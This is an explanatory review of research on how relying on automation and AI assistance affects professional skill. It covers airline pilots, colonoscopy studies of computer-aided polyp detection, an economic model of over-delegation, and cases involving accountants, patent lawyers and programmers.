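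The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight without the computer. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the radio to a beacon, so they hadn't forgotten how the equipment worked. But seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six failed to fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no significant navigation error.

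The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that would normally warn of a fault. When the altimeter failed, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters, and 12 drifted from their assigned altitude. The pilots who reported some practice at dealing with puzzling instruments did no better than the rest, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar faults.

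These results fit the finding that physical skills last longer than cognitive ones. Mengelkoch and colleagues (1971) saw the same pattern in an earlier experiment, in which they trained pilots, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots kept most of their skill at handling the controls, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position.

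The practice model could also explain the difference. Casner's pilots still did a little hand-flying but no beacon navigation, so their navigation would have declined more even if both skills fade at the same rate without practice. Both explanations are probably partly right. The pilots coped fairly well without the flight director even though only two of them practised flying without it, which suggests that hand-flying is more durable.

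Casner and colleagues had no record of how well these pilots navigated earlier in their careers, and did not test a comparable group who had never relied on the computer. The errors therefore show what the pilots could no longer do reliably, but don't measure how much skill they had lost. Park and colleagues are wrong to treat a 38% failure rate on such a task as a 38% decline in capability.

What pilots do while the computer navigates might also matter. Roughly every two minutes, the researchers asked them what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their skills by following the computer's work closely. But easily distracted pilots might simply have made more mistakes that day, and a correlation from 16 people is very imprecise.

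Hand-flying can also suffer from lack of practice. In *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), 57 Airbus pilots flew an approach and landing without automatic guidance. Their level of practice and training had a significant effect on their performance. The groups compared differed in both practice and training, so the study can't isolate the effect of recent practice.

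The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has encouraged pilots to fly by hand since at least 2013. According to AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills*, the FAA issued an alert that year reporting an increase in handling errors and warning that continuous use of automation could make pilots slower to recover an aircraft from a dangerous state.

Werfelman (2017) describes a second alert, in which the FAA advised airlines to adopt training and operating policies that encourage manual flight, with crews deciding when conditions are suitable. *AI's Potential to Help, Hinder, or Hollow Out Human Expertise* (Dinerstein, 2025) quotes the agency's suggestion that pilots periodically fly the whole departure and arrival by hand, and perhaps the entire flight. In its alert, the FAA advises against fixed quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific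 evidence supports them.

The 2017 alert defines manual flight mainly by how the pilot controls the aircraft's movement. A pilot can follow its advice by practising hand control while the computer navigates, and so neglect navigation, the skill that fades faster. A working group advising the FAA cited Casner's finding that cognitive skills erode quickly without practice, although its task was to recommend changes to manual flying. The FAA's later guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), covers monitoring and managing automated systems as well as hand-flying.

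### Why AI users may not notice the loss

Macnamara and colleagues (2024), whose work Cash and colleagues draw on, argue that people who use AI may not realise their skills are fading, whereas someone who hasn't played the piano for a year expects to play badly. A surgeon who uses an AI assistant to help them find their way through a patient's anatomy still operates regularly, and the operations still go well. The surgeon may therefore feel as skilled as ever and not consider how they would manage without it.

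The practice model shows how large the hidden loss could be. Suppose CADe marks 95% of polyps, and a doctor who used to find 90% unaided stops looking and responds only to the marks. The doctor now finds 95%, but after six months would find only 49% with the software off.

Macnamara and colleagues also expect AI to erode skills more than older automation did. An autopilot follows fixed rules within known limits, while an AI assistant can recognise patterns and suggest what to do, and these are the cognitive skills that fade fastest. At the time, they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills, so they based this prediction on the retention and aviation studies. Researchers have since begun to test it, most prominently in the Polish study of endoscopists.

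People seem to underestimate skill loss even when they know they have stopped practising. ACSH's *When AI Takes Over* describes an experiment in which participants learned a skill and predicted how much of it they would lose. Two weeks later, just before trying the skill again, they predicted the loss more accurately but still underestimated it by 36%. AI users who think they are still practising could easily underestimate their loss by more.

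People may keep relying too much on AI even when they know they are doing it. INSEAD Knowledge reports that students in one study did this. They may still have misjudged how much it was weakening their own skills, since a person can know how often they ask for help without knowing how well they would do alone.

### Why someone who foresees the loss might accept it

*The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) shows mathematically that better information about the consequences might not stop people from delegating too much to AI. In its model, a decision-maker knows exactly how AI will erode a worker's skill, still chooses to use the AI, and ends up with a less productive worker than before.

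Let a be the share of work done with AI, S the worker's skill, and M the highest skill the worker could reach. The worker's output is

(1 − a)·S + (α + β·S − γ·a)·a

The first part is what the worker produces unaided. In the second, α is how much the AI contributes regardless of who uses it, and β is how much its value depends on the user's skill. The γ term reflects the fact that people delegate the easiest work first, so each further bit of delegation gains less. Skill changes at the rate

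κ·(1 − a)·(M − S) − κ·a·S

where κ is the speed of both learning and forgetting. Skill eventually settles at M·(1 − a), so a worker who uses AI for half of the work ends up with half of their potential skill.

A well-informed person can choose a level of AI use that lowers their output in the long run. For example, suppose M, β and γ are all 1, κ is 0.3 per year, and the decision-maker discounts the future at 10% a year, as in one of Caosun and Aral's illustrations. If α is also 1, the best choice is to use AI for 12.5% of the work. Output jumps from 1 to about 1.11, then declines as skill erodes. It drops below 1 after about seven years and settles at 0.98.

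The gains come before the losses, and the discounted total is higher than it would have been without AI, so the decision-maker hasn't made a mistake. Workers who make this choice for themselves are in effect trading some of their later productivity for more now.

The result depends heavily on the discount rate. In the example, which uses a rate of 10%, AI reduces long-run output when α is between 0.75 and 1.25. Below that range AI isn't worth using, and above it AI is useful enough to make up for the lost skill. At a rate of 1%, the harmful range would shrink to about 0.97 to 1.03. It disappears as the decision-maker comes to value the future as much as the present.

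Two other assumptions affect the result in the same direction. In the model, people cannot learn from using AI, for example by studying its explanations or developing new skills. The AI's usefulness also stays constant. An AI that improved enough to raise α above 1.25 would leave the worker more productive in the long run, even though their unassisted skill would have declined further.

The equal rates of learning and forgetting make moderate AI use look harmful to skill. With learning nine times as fast as forgetting, as in the practice model, an expert who delegates half the work keeps a skill of 0.82 instead of falling to half their potential. Caosun and Aral say that unequal rates don't change their results qualitatively, but such rates could greatly change the size of the loss.

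Because the model has only one skill, it also can't represent an expert who delegates some sub-tasks and keeps others. Adding more skills would not be enough to fix this. If five skills each followed the model's equation, delegating a fifth of the work would reduce average skill by a fifth, whether the expert spread the delegation evenly or concentrated it on one skill. Concentrating it would lower the average more than spreading it only if the first few cases an expert practises preserve more skill than later ones. Tatel's finding about occasional practice suggests that they do, at least for accuracy.

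Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" only for cases where workers would have been better off over their whole careers without AI. In their model, this can happen when a manager decides how much the worker uses AI and cares less about the distant future than the worker does, but not when workers decide for themselves and value skill only for what it adds to their output. In one example, a manager who expects to stay three years has the worker use AI for 26% of the work, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14%. Under the manager's choice, the worker's skill settles at 75% of its potential instead of 86%.

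The skill gap between workers can also widen when the AI's usefulness depends little on their expertise. Less skilled workers gain more from the AI, so they use it more, lose skill and come to need it even more. More skilled workers have less reason to use it, so they keep improving through practice. If these effects are strong enough, the less skilled workers eventually lose all their skill, while the more skilled reach their full potential. Among the Canadian endoscopists, early-career doctors relied on CADe most, which fits the first step of this pattern.

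## What colonoscopy studies found when the AI was switched off

Endoscopists use CADe concurrently, while they search for polyps, so it isn't strictly a second opinion. They may therefore get little practice at noticing polyps themselves, whereas an expert who judges first still practises the whole task. If endoscopists keep their skill even so, experts who really do judge first should keep theirs too. A loss of skill would mainly be a warning for experts who judge first in name but leave part of the search to the AI.

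We can learn little from these results about how AI affects other skills, such as diagnosing a patient from a written case or choosing a treatment, because CADe takes over only the spotting of polyps. But colonoscopy is convenient for studying skill loss because doctors perform it often, clinics already record what they find, and the software can be switched off completely.

### The Polish study

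Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced CADe. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial of the software and started using it between 25 November and 14 December 2021. From then on, the date determined whether the software was on, so the same doctors saw its marks on the screen on some days and not on others.

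The researchers examined diagnostic colonoscopies from about three months before the software arrived to about three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the software arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

Working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the software was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The ADR fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.89).

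The totals that Budzyń and colleagues give for each centre show where the fall occurred.

| Centre | ADR without AI, before | ADR without AI, after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

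Most of the fall occurred at the two centres that had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low results to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why Centre 3 fell further than Centre 2, but not why all four centres fell, because centres that had started unusually low should have risen.

### No comparison group, and different patients

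The study had no comparison group of doctors who worked the same months without ever using CADe, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the ADR. Sánchez lists season, time trends and a different mix of patients among the possibilities.

One large known change is that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the software arrived to 1,382 afterwards, counting those with and without AI. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload may have left doctors with less time or made them more tired.

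But the doctors may not have been much busier overall, because the count excludes the screening colonoscopies that the centres had stopped doing. For the period before the software arrived, the four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 procedures. That would be a surprising coincidence if these were all the eligible procedures, as the researchers describe them. If the centres had aimed for about 200 each, part of the apparent rise in workload would be an artefact of that target.

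The more serious concern is that the patients may have changed. People from a waiting list may have fewer adenomas than those seen promptly. The reason for the colonoscopy is missing from the records in 37% of cases, so the researchers could only roughly adjust for this.

Budzyń and colleagues could adjust better for age and sex. The share of men rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, which should have raised the ADR by about 0.6 points, since doctors found adenomas in 30.2% of men and 22.6% of women. The researchers argue that this makes the fall more striking. But the median age also dropped from 62 to 59, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and only 14.8% of younger ones. If the share of older patients fell by about five points, the ADR would fall by about one point. The two changes roughly cancel out, and adjustment barely moved the odds ratio, from 0.70 to 0.69.

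In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a critical appraisal for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) still expects some differences between the patients to remain after adjustment. Zhou also notes that the researchers had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the scope back. Doctors who withdraw faster see less, so these data would have shown whether the Polish doctors had started to hurry.

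### How much depends on a few doctors

The average doctor in the study performed about 42 colonoscopies without AI before the software arrived and 34 without it afterwards. With so few procedures, a doctor whose true ADR stayed at 25% would have roughly a one in three chance of seeing their measured ADR change by ten points or more through luck. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist at Temple University Hospital, made a similar point to GI & Hepatology News but still called the overall result "certainly a signal".

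Combining the results of all 19 doctors reduces the effect of individual luck, and only four of them improved. But the five women, who performed about a quarter of the procedures, account for about two thirds of the fall. Their ADR dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

There is no obvious reason why CADe should affect women more. More likely, a few doctors changed a lot, for whatever reason, and several of them were women. The confidence interval for the six-point fall was calculated as if each colonoscopy were an independent observation, so it probably understates the uncertainty about how 19 other doctors would respond.

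### What the other measures show

The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). The average for advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) call these results hard to reconcile with genuine skill loss.

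This objection is weak for adenomas per colonoscopy, which fell by a fifth, the same proportion as the adenoma detection rate (ADR). The fall missed statistical significance because the number of adenomas found varies much more from patient to patient than whether any were found.

The study gives no sign that the doctors missed more of the dangerous growths, but it was too small to rule this out. Advanced adenomas were so rare that the confidence interval allows for a fall of almost half in their detection rate. Doctors who were looking less carefully would also be expected to miss small, flat adenomas before large ones, so even if they found as many advanced adenomas as before, they may have been less careful.

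The ADR with the software on is more puzzling. At 25.3% (186 of 734), it was also lower than the 28.4% the doctors had achieved before they had any software, although the difference could be due to chance. If the doctors had only become worse at noticing polyps on the screen, CADe should have made up for it by marking them. The low ADR suggests either that they had also become worse at aiming the camera and opening folds, or that the patients had fewer adenomas to find, which would lower the ADR whether the software was on or off, without any change in the doctors.

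Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same figures differently, suggesting that the benefit of CADe in earlier randomised trials may partly reflect a decline in doctors' performance when they work without AI. In the months after the software arrived, the ADR was 2.9 points higher with it than without it, and a researcher who saw only those months would credit the software with the gain. Zhou replies that this explanation of the earlier trials is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI before.

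### The letters and the reply

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter that shares the study's title, propose that the doctors had reallocated their skills. When a tool reliably watches for polyps, a doctor may spend less attention on each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. On this view, a lower ADR without AI is the price of doing other things better.

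The Polish figures offer little support for this. If doctors had used the attention they saved to expose more of the bowel, they should have found more adenomas with the software on than they did before, but they found fewer. However, the study did not measure how well they exposed the bowel or classified growths, so it can't rule out an improvement in either.

In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry about serrated lesions, precancerous growths that the study left out of the ADR. They also cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when CADe was on, and infer that doctors wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. The experiment is evidence that doctors look differently while CADe is on, but not that they look less carefully once it is switched off.

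The Polish researchers became more cautious after publication. When the study appeared in August 2025, they told GI & Hepatology News that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". In their reply to the letters that December, they called the work hypothesis-generating and said the field needed high-quality studies to find out whether the effect was real. They agreed that the decline might be greater for serrated lesions, which take more mental effort to recognise, and that this too needed testing.

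### Is three months long enough to lose a skill?

Osmani doubts that clinicians averaging more than 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. The practice model from earlier gives a rough estimate of the decay to expect.

After the software arrived, 47% of the colonoscopies in the study were still done without AI. If the doctors had made no attempt to notice polyps in the other 53%, then with the same rates of learning and forgetting as before, their skill would have dropped from 0.90 to 0.83 over three months and averaged about 0.86. That is a loss of 5%, but the ADR fell by 21%. Even if they had made no attempt on any day, their skill would have averaged 0.78, a loss of 14%. The ADR should also fall by less than skill does, because a doctor who misses one of a patient's adenomas may still find another.

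Forgetting could explain the Polish result only if it were several times faster than in the model. Reduced effort could explain it without that assumption, because doctors may try less hard from the first day without AI. A doctor who responded to the AI's marks yesterday may still half-expect them today. Budzyń and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, and cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected fewer cancers when they expected help from AI.

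When ADR fell within the three months could help to show why it fell. If the doctors were making less effort, their ADR should have dropped soon after the software arrived and then stayed level. If they were forgetting, it should have kept falling until March. If the cause was the influx of waiting-list patients, the drop should have come in January, after Poland suspended screening. The researchers compared only the two periods as a whole. Their records are dated and should allow a month-by-month analysis, but with 648 procedures the monthly figures would be very imprecise.

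### Three years at a Japanese hospital

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital installed CADe in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The same doctors worked in both, so they kept alternating between using the software and working without it, as the Polish doctors did.

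The researchers analysed 4,712 patients, half examined with CADe and half without, after matching the two groups to make them similar. They divided the doctors into high detectors, whose ADR had been at least 25% before the software arrived, and low detectors. They then tracked each group of doctors with a cumulative sum, a running score that rises when a doctor finds an adenoma and falls when the doctor doesn't. With a target of 25%, for example, the score might rise by 0.75 for each colonoscopy that finds an adenoma and fall by 0.25 for each one that doesn't. It then stays level for a doctor who is exactly on target and bends downwards for one who is getting worse.

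In the procedures without CADe, the high detectors' scores rose faster over time, and the low detectors' trend did not change significantly. Okumura and colleagues conclude that unassisted detection did not decline.

Regression to the mean makes the high detectors' improvement more convincing and the low detectors' flat trend less so. Some high detectors had probably been lucky in the earlier period, so the group would be expected to decline slightly, but it improved. Some low detectors had probably been unlucky, so their group should have improved even without any change in skill. Its flat trend could therefore hide a small decline in skill.

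Three years is also long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. If ordinary practice would have raised their ADR by four points and exposure to CADe had lowered it by two, the researchers would have seen a two-point rise and no sign of deskilling. To detect the loss, they needed a comparison group of similar doctors who never used CADe, and the study had none. A cumulative sum over three years might also hide a dip in the first few months, the period the Polish study measured.

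The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the study the first robust evidence that long-term use of CADe does not deskill endoscopists. It notes that the study took place at a single centre and included no beginners, and that some of the researchers had developed the software. But it wrongly says that the Polish study found the largest decline among less experienced endoscopists. All 19 Polish doctors were experienced, and Budzyń and colleagues reported no comparison by level of experience.

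Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors in Okumura's study found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancers in the group without CADe. They suggest that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura and colleagues answer that the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, so doctors would hardly have needed software to see them, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the matching had not captured.

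The counts and rates in the reply do not quite match. It reports 31 cancers (1.8%) without CADe and 16 (0.7%) with it, but with 2,356 patients in each group, 31 cancers would be 1.3%. It also reports 79 high-grade adenomas (4.6%) without CADe and 72 (3.0%) with it, but those counts would give 3.4% and 3.1%. Judging by the counts, the groups seem to differ in cancers but hardly at all in high-grade adenomas.

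This dispute is about what doctors miss while CADe is on, not whether they get worse without it, but it also affects the main result. If the patients without CADe really had more disease, the doctors had more to find, so a steady detection rate is weaker evidence that their skills held up.

### Before, during and after CADe in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had CADe, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Each doctor aimed for at least 100 procedures per phase. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and seven were less experienced, with 100 to 1,000.

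The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, rather than the ADR. The Norwegian quality registry records this measure without waiting for laboratory results.

| Doctors | Before CADe | With CADe | After CADe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |

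For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). Three of the six did better after CADe than before it, and three did worse. Part of the small overall fall was probably due to a change in the mix of patients. Fewer were having check-ups after earlier polyps or cancer, and doctors find polyps much more often in that group. This change alone would lower the rate by nearly a percentage point.

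The less experienced doctors found more while CADe was on (odds ratio 1.43, 1.11 to 1.84), but they did not keep the gain after it was switched off. Giving each doctor equal weight, their average rate rose from 31.8% to 38.6% and then fell to 30.1%. The group's overall rate kept more than half of the gain, but this is misleading. Three of the seven doctors, all of whom had started with below-average rates, performed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the overall rate.

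The researchers' statistical model, which allows for differences between doctors, also shows no clear difference between the first and last phases (odds ratio 1.03, 0.79 to 1.34). This figure does not adjust for the patients, who in the last phase were older and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes make polyps more likely, so adjustment would probably lower it. The software thus helped these doctors while it was on, but little of the improvement lasted. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later performance among doctors who had trained with CADe, but that concerns acquiring a skill rather than keeping one.

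### Why Norway and Poland may differ

Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured unassisted performance, the Polish doctors were still using CADe on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that any deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using the software. That pattern would fit reduced effort better than a loss of skill.

The experienced Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss of skill, even though they used CADe throughout a phase that lasted several months. The Polish doctors still worked without it about half the time, so if they had been losing skill through lack of practice, the Norwegian doctors should have lost more.

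However, decay followed by quick recovery could produce the same result. In the practice model, a doctor who did no noticing for five months would fall from 0.90 to 0.55, then average 0.81 over the next four months of full practice. That loss of about 10% would take the experienced doctors from 28.3% to about 25.6%. The trial can't exclude this, since its confidence interval runs from 23.1% to 30.7%. Pedersen and colleagues give a single figure for the whole last phase. Comparing each doctor's first 20 colonoscopies after CADe with the later ones would be more informative, though still imprecise.

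The experienced Norwegian doctors may also not have come to rely on CADe. It made no difference to how many polyps they found, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked the software and used it half-heartedly, as many senior endoscopists in the Canadian interviews did. Doctors who ignore the software's marks keep practising finding polyps themselves, so the trial would then show that experienced doctors keep their skill when they hardly rely on CADe. That is less reassuring than if they had kept it after relying on CADe heavily.

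The studies also used different measures. The Polish ADR includes adenomas of every size, while the Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 mm. CADe helps most with tiny polyps, so doctors would be most likely to stop looking for those themselves, and the Norwegian measure could have missed such a change. Larger polyps are more dangerous, though, so a loss confined to tiny ones would matter less to patients.

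Still, the timing explanation does not fit the Japanese study, where doctors also alternated between CADe and unassisted work but did not get worse. The odds ratios for experienced doctors, 0.69 in Poland and 0.93 in Norway, are also closer than the headlines suggest. If both estimate the same effect, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Both studies are compatible with a modest loss of two or three points.

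### The Veterans study

A much larger study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), compared facilities with and without computer-aided detection (CADe) but did not test endoscopists with the AI switched off. The US Veterans Health Administration gave CADe devices to 42 randomly chosen facilities and used 97 others as controls. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with CADe and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The data cover more than 334,000 colonoscopies and 816 endoscopists.

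The researchers had no record of whether the doctor used CADe in any particular procedure, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. In a survey of 124 of the endoscopists, about three quarters said they used it in more than 80% of screening and surveillance colonoscopies. The 54.9% therefore averages procedures done with and without CADe.

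An average like this is compatible with a large loss of unassisted skill. Suppose doctors used CADe in 80% of procedures. An overall ADR of 54.9% could then come from 56% with CADe and 50.5% without it, which would mean almost no loss of unassisted skill. It could also come from 58% with CADe and 42.5% without it, which would mean a loss of about eight points. Dominitz and colleagues therefore say that the effect on deskilling remains undetermined. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) summarises an accompanying editorial, which raises the concern that CADe could hide trainees' weaknesses until they work without it.

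The study helps address the suggestion that the benefits of CADe in earlier trials came partly from a decline in the comparison groups, because it compared facilities with CADe to separate facilities that had not received the devices. Detection at the facilities with CADe still rose by about five points relative to the others. At least in this health system, CADe raised detection above what doctors achieved without any exposure to it.

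The control facilities also show how much an ADR can change without AI. Their ADR changed by less than a percentage point, compared with the six-point fall in Poland. But they had a very large number of patients, which reduces chance variation, and the researchers describe no disruption like the suspension of Polish screening.

### Which result deserves most weight

| Study | Doctors and setting | Comparison of unassisted work | Result | Main weakness |
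|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced doctors, four Polish centres | Three months before CADe and three months after it arrived, with AI on or off by date | ADR fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No control group, and screening stopped midway |
| Okumura and colleagues | High and low detectors, one Japanese centre, no novices | Trend over three years in rooms without CADe | No decline | Ordinary improvement could hide a loss |
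| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced and 7 less experienced doctors, three Norwegian clinics | Before CADe and after its removal | No clear change in either group | Few doctors, and no count of polyps under 5 mm |
| Dominitz and colleagues | 816 doctors, 139 US Veterans facilities | None | Unassisted ADR unknown | No record of when doctors used CADe |

The Norwegian trial deserves the most weight on whether experienced endoscopists lose their skill. The researchers designed it to answer this question and removed the software completely. It included 2,120 unassisted colonoscopies by experienced doctors, compared with 1,443 in the Polish study. Its result makes a lasting loss as large as the one in the Polish study unlikely, at least for polyps of 5 mm or more. It can't rule out a smaller loss, or one that doctors reversed within weeks through practice.

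The Polish study is still the best evidence for a different danger, that doctors who normally have CADe perform worse on the days when it is off. Hospitals will sometimes lose the software to a breakdown or cyberattack, and patients examined that day will not benefit if their doctors' performance recovers a month later. But the evidence is weak, because the change in patients could explain much of the fall, and the Japanese doctors, who worked under a similar arrangement, showed no decline. Okumura's study is somewhat reassuring about the long run, though less than its length and size suggest.

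None of the four studies randomly assigned some doctors to use CADe and others to go without, then tested both groups with the software off. The Veterans Health Administration came close, because it had already randomised its facilities and could have switched the devices off for a few weeks at the 42 that had them, then compared their ADR with that of the 97 without them. The agency has since decided to buy CADe for every facility, GI & Hepatology News reports, so that comparison group is disappearing. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work with and without AI for set periods in random order.

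## What studies of other professions show

The colonoscopy studies mainly tested one skill, spotting growths on a video. Researchers have studied other skills in accountants, lawyers, programmers and chess players. Some of this work concerns skills that people lost or never learned. In some studies, people did better on their own after using AI.

### Accountants who could no longer do the work

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the clearest accounts of professionals losing a skill they had delegated. The study took place at an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees, where some accountants managed the records of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, which lose value over time. A client's accounts and its tax return can record this loss differently, so the accountant has to track the difference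 from year to year under tax rules that often change.

In 2008, the firm bought conventional, non-AI software for this work. The accountants entered the price of each asset and chose a depreciation method. The software did the calculations and produced a report that looked like the tax office's own form. The accountants remained legally responsible for the reports.

Seven years later, managers replaced the software to simplify the firm's computer systems. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the differences between accounting and tax depreciation. The old software had done this automatically, and one accountant said they hadn't known it needed doing. The firm had to call in consultants from the software's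 maker.

Some of this was loss of skill and some was failure to learn. One accountant with long experience of fixed assets felt unsure how to do the task once the software was gone. Two others joined around the time the software arrived and never learned the finer points. The tax rules had also changed in the meantime, so even an accountant who remembered everything from 2008 would have been partly out of date.

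The accountants rebuilt their skills by studying the law, working out the old software's calculations from past client files, and attending compulsory training. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues relied on interviews with 16 people, 13 of them at the firm, and had no test results from before or after. They came across the problem by chance while studying automation more generally, so the case shows that such a loss can happen but not how often it does.

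### Why nobody noticed for seven years

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a cycle in which the accountants came to trust the software because its reports were accurate. They no longer checked its reports, followed how it reached its figures or kept up with the tax rules. One often stopped listening during internal training, and another copied the software's suggested replies when the tax office asked questions. As their knowledge faded, doing the work by hand would have become harder, which gave them more reason to rely on the software.

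A similar cycle affected the managers, who saw faster work and no new errors. They made one accountant responsible for attending outside courses and passing on the lessons. They encouraged the others to attend but did not require it, and nobody tested what they knew. With no errors to explain, they had no obvious business case for more training. The accountant who had attended the courses left soon after the managers decided to drop the software.

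The accountants' loss of skill did not show in their work, because the software made fewer mistakes than they had. They rarely looked at the software's explanations of its calculations. Knowing they could look up the reasoning at any time may have made them feel less need to understand it.

These accountants had stopped forming their own opinion first, so they were not using the software as a second opinion. Their case is therefore most relevant to experts who are supposed to judge first but no longer do so for part of the task.

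### Patent lawyers after three months with AI

A randomised trial of 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms had a more encouraging result. The economist David Autor and colleagues gave some of the lawyers access to AI for three months, then tested them all without it. The Signal, a newsletter, reports that those who had used AI scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the others, which would put the average AI user at about the 63rd percentile of the comparison group.

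Senior lawyers gained the most, at 0.45 standard deviations. According to Yao, junior lawyers showed no average gain but were more likely than the comparison group to do either well or badly. Autor's team thinks AI helped some juniors learn faster, while others relied on it instead of learning.

Unlike any of the colonoscopy studies, the trial had both a randomly chosen comparison group and a test with the AI off. It suggests that experienced professionals can use AI for three months, about as long as the Polish doctors did, without getting worse. But the AI may not account for all of the gain. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor), describes training in how to apply AI to patent drafting as well as access to the tool, and the training itself may have taught the lawyers something about drafting.

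The tool could write a draft for a lawyer or criticise one the lawyer had written, and only the second use lets the lawyer practise drafting. Some junior lawyers may have asked for drafts and others for criticism, which would help explain why their results diverged.

### Software engineers learning a new tool

Experienced people also have to learn new things, and AI can hinder that learning. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a trial, run through an Anthropic fellowship programme, in which 52 programmers learned to use Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before, although more than half had been programming for at least seven years.

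The participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks as fast as they could. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. They then took a quiz on Trio without AI. Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports average scores of 50% for those who had used AI and 67% for those who hadn't. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.

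The programmers with AI were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent many minutes writing questions to it. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the median programmer with AI ran into one, so those without AI got more practice at fixing errors.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

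| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions at first, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
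| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

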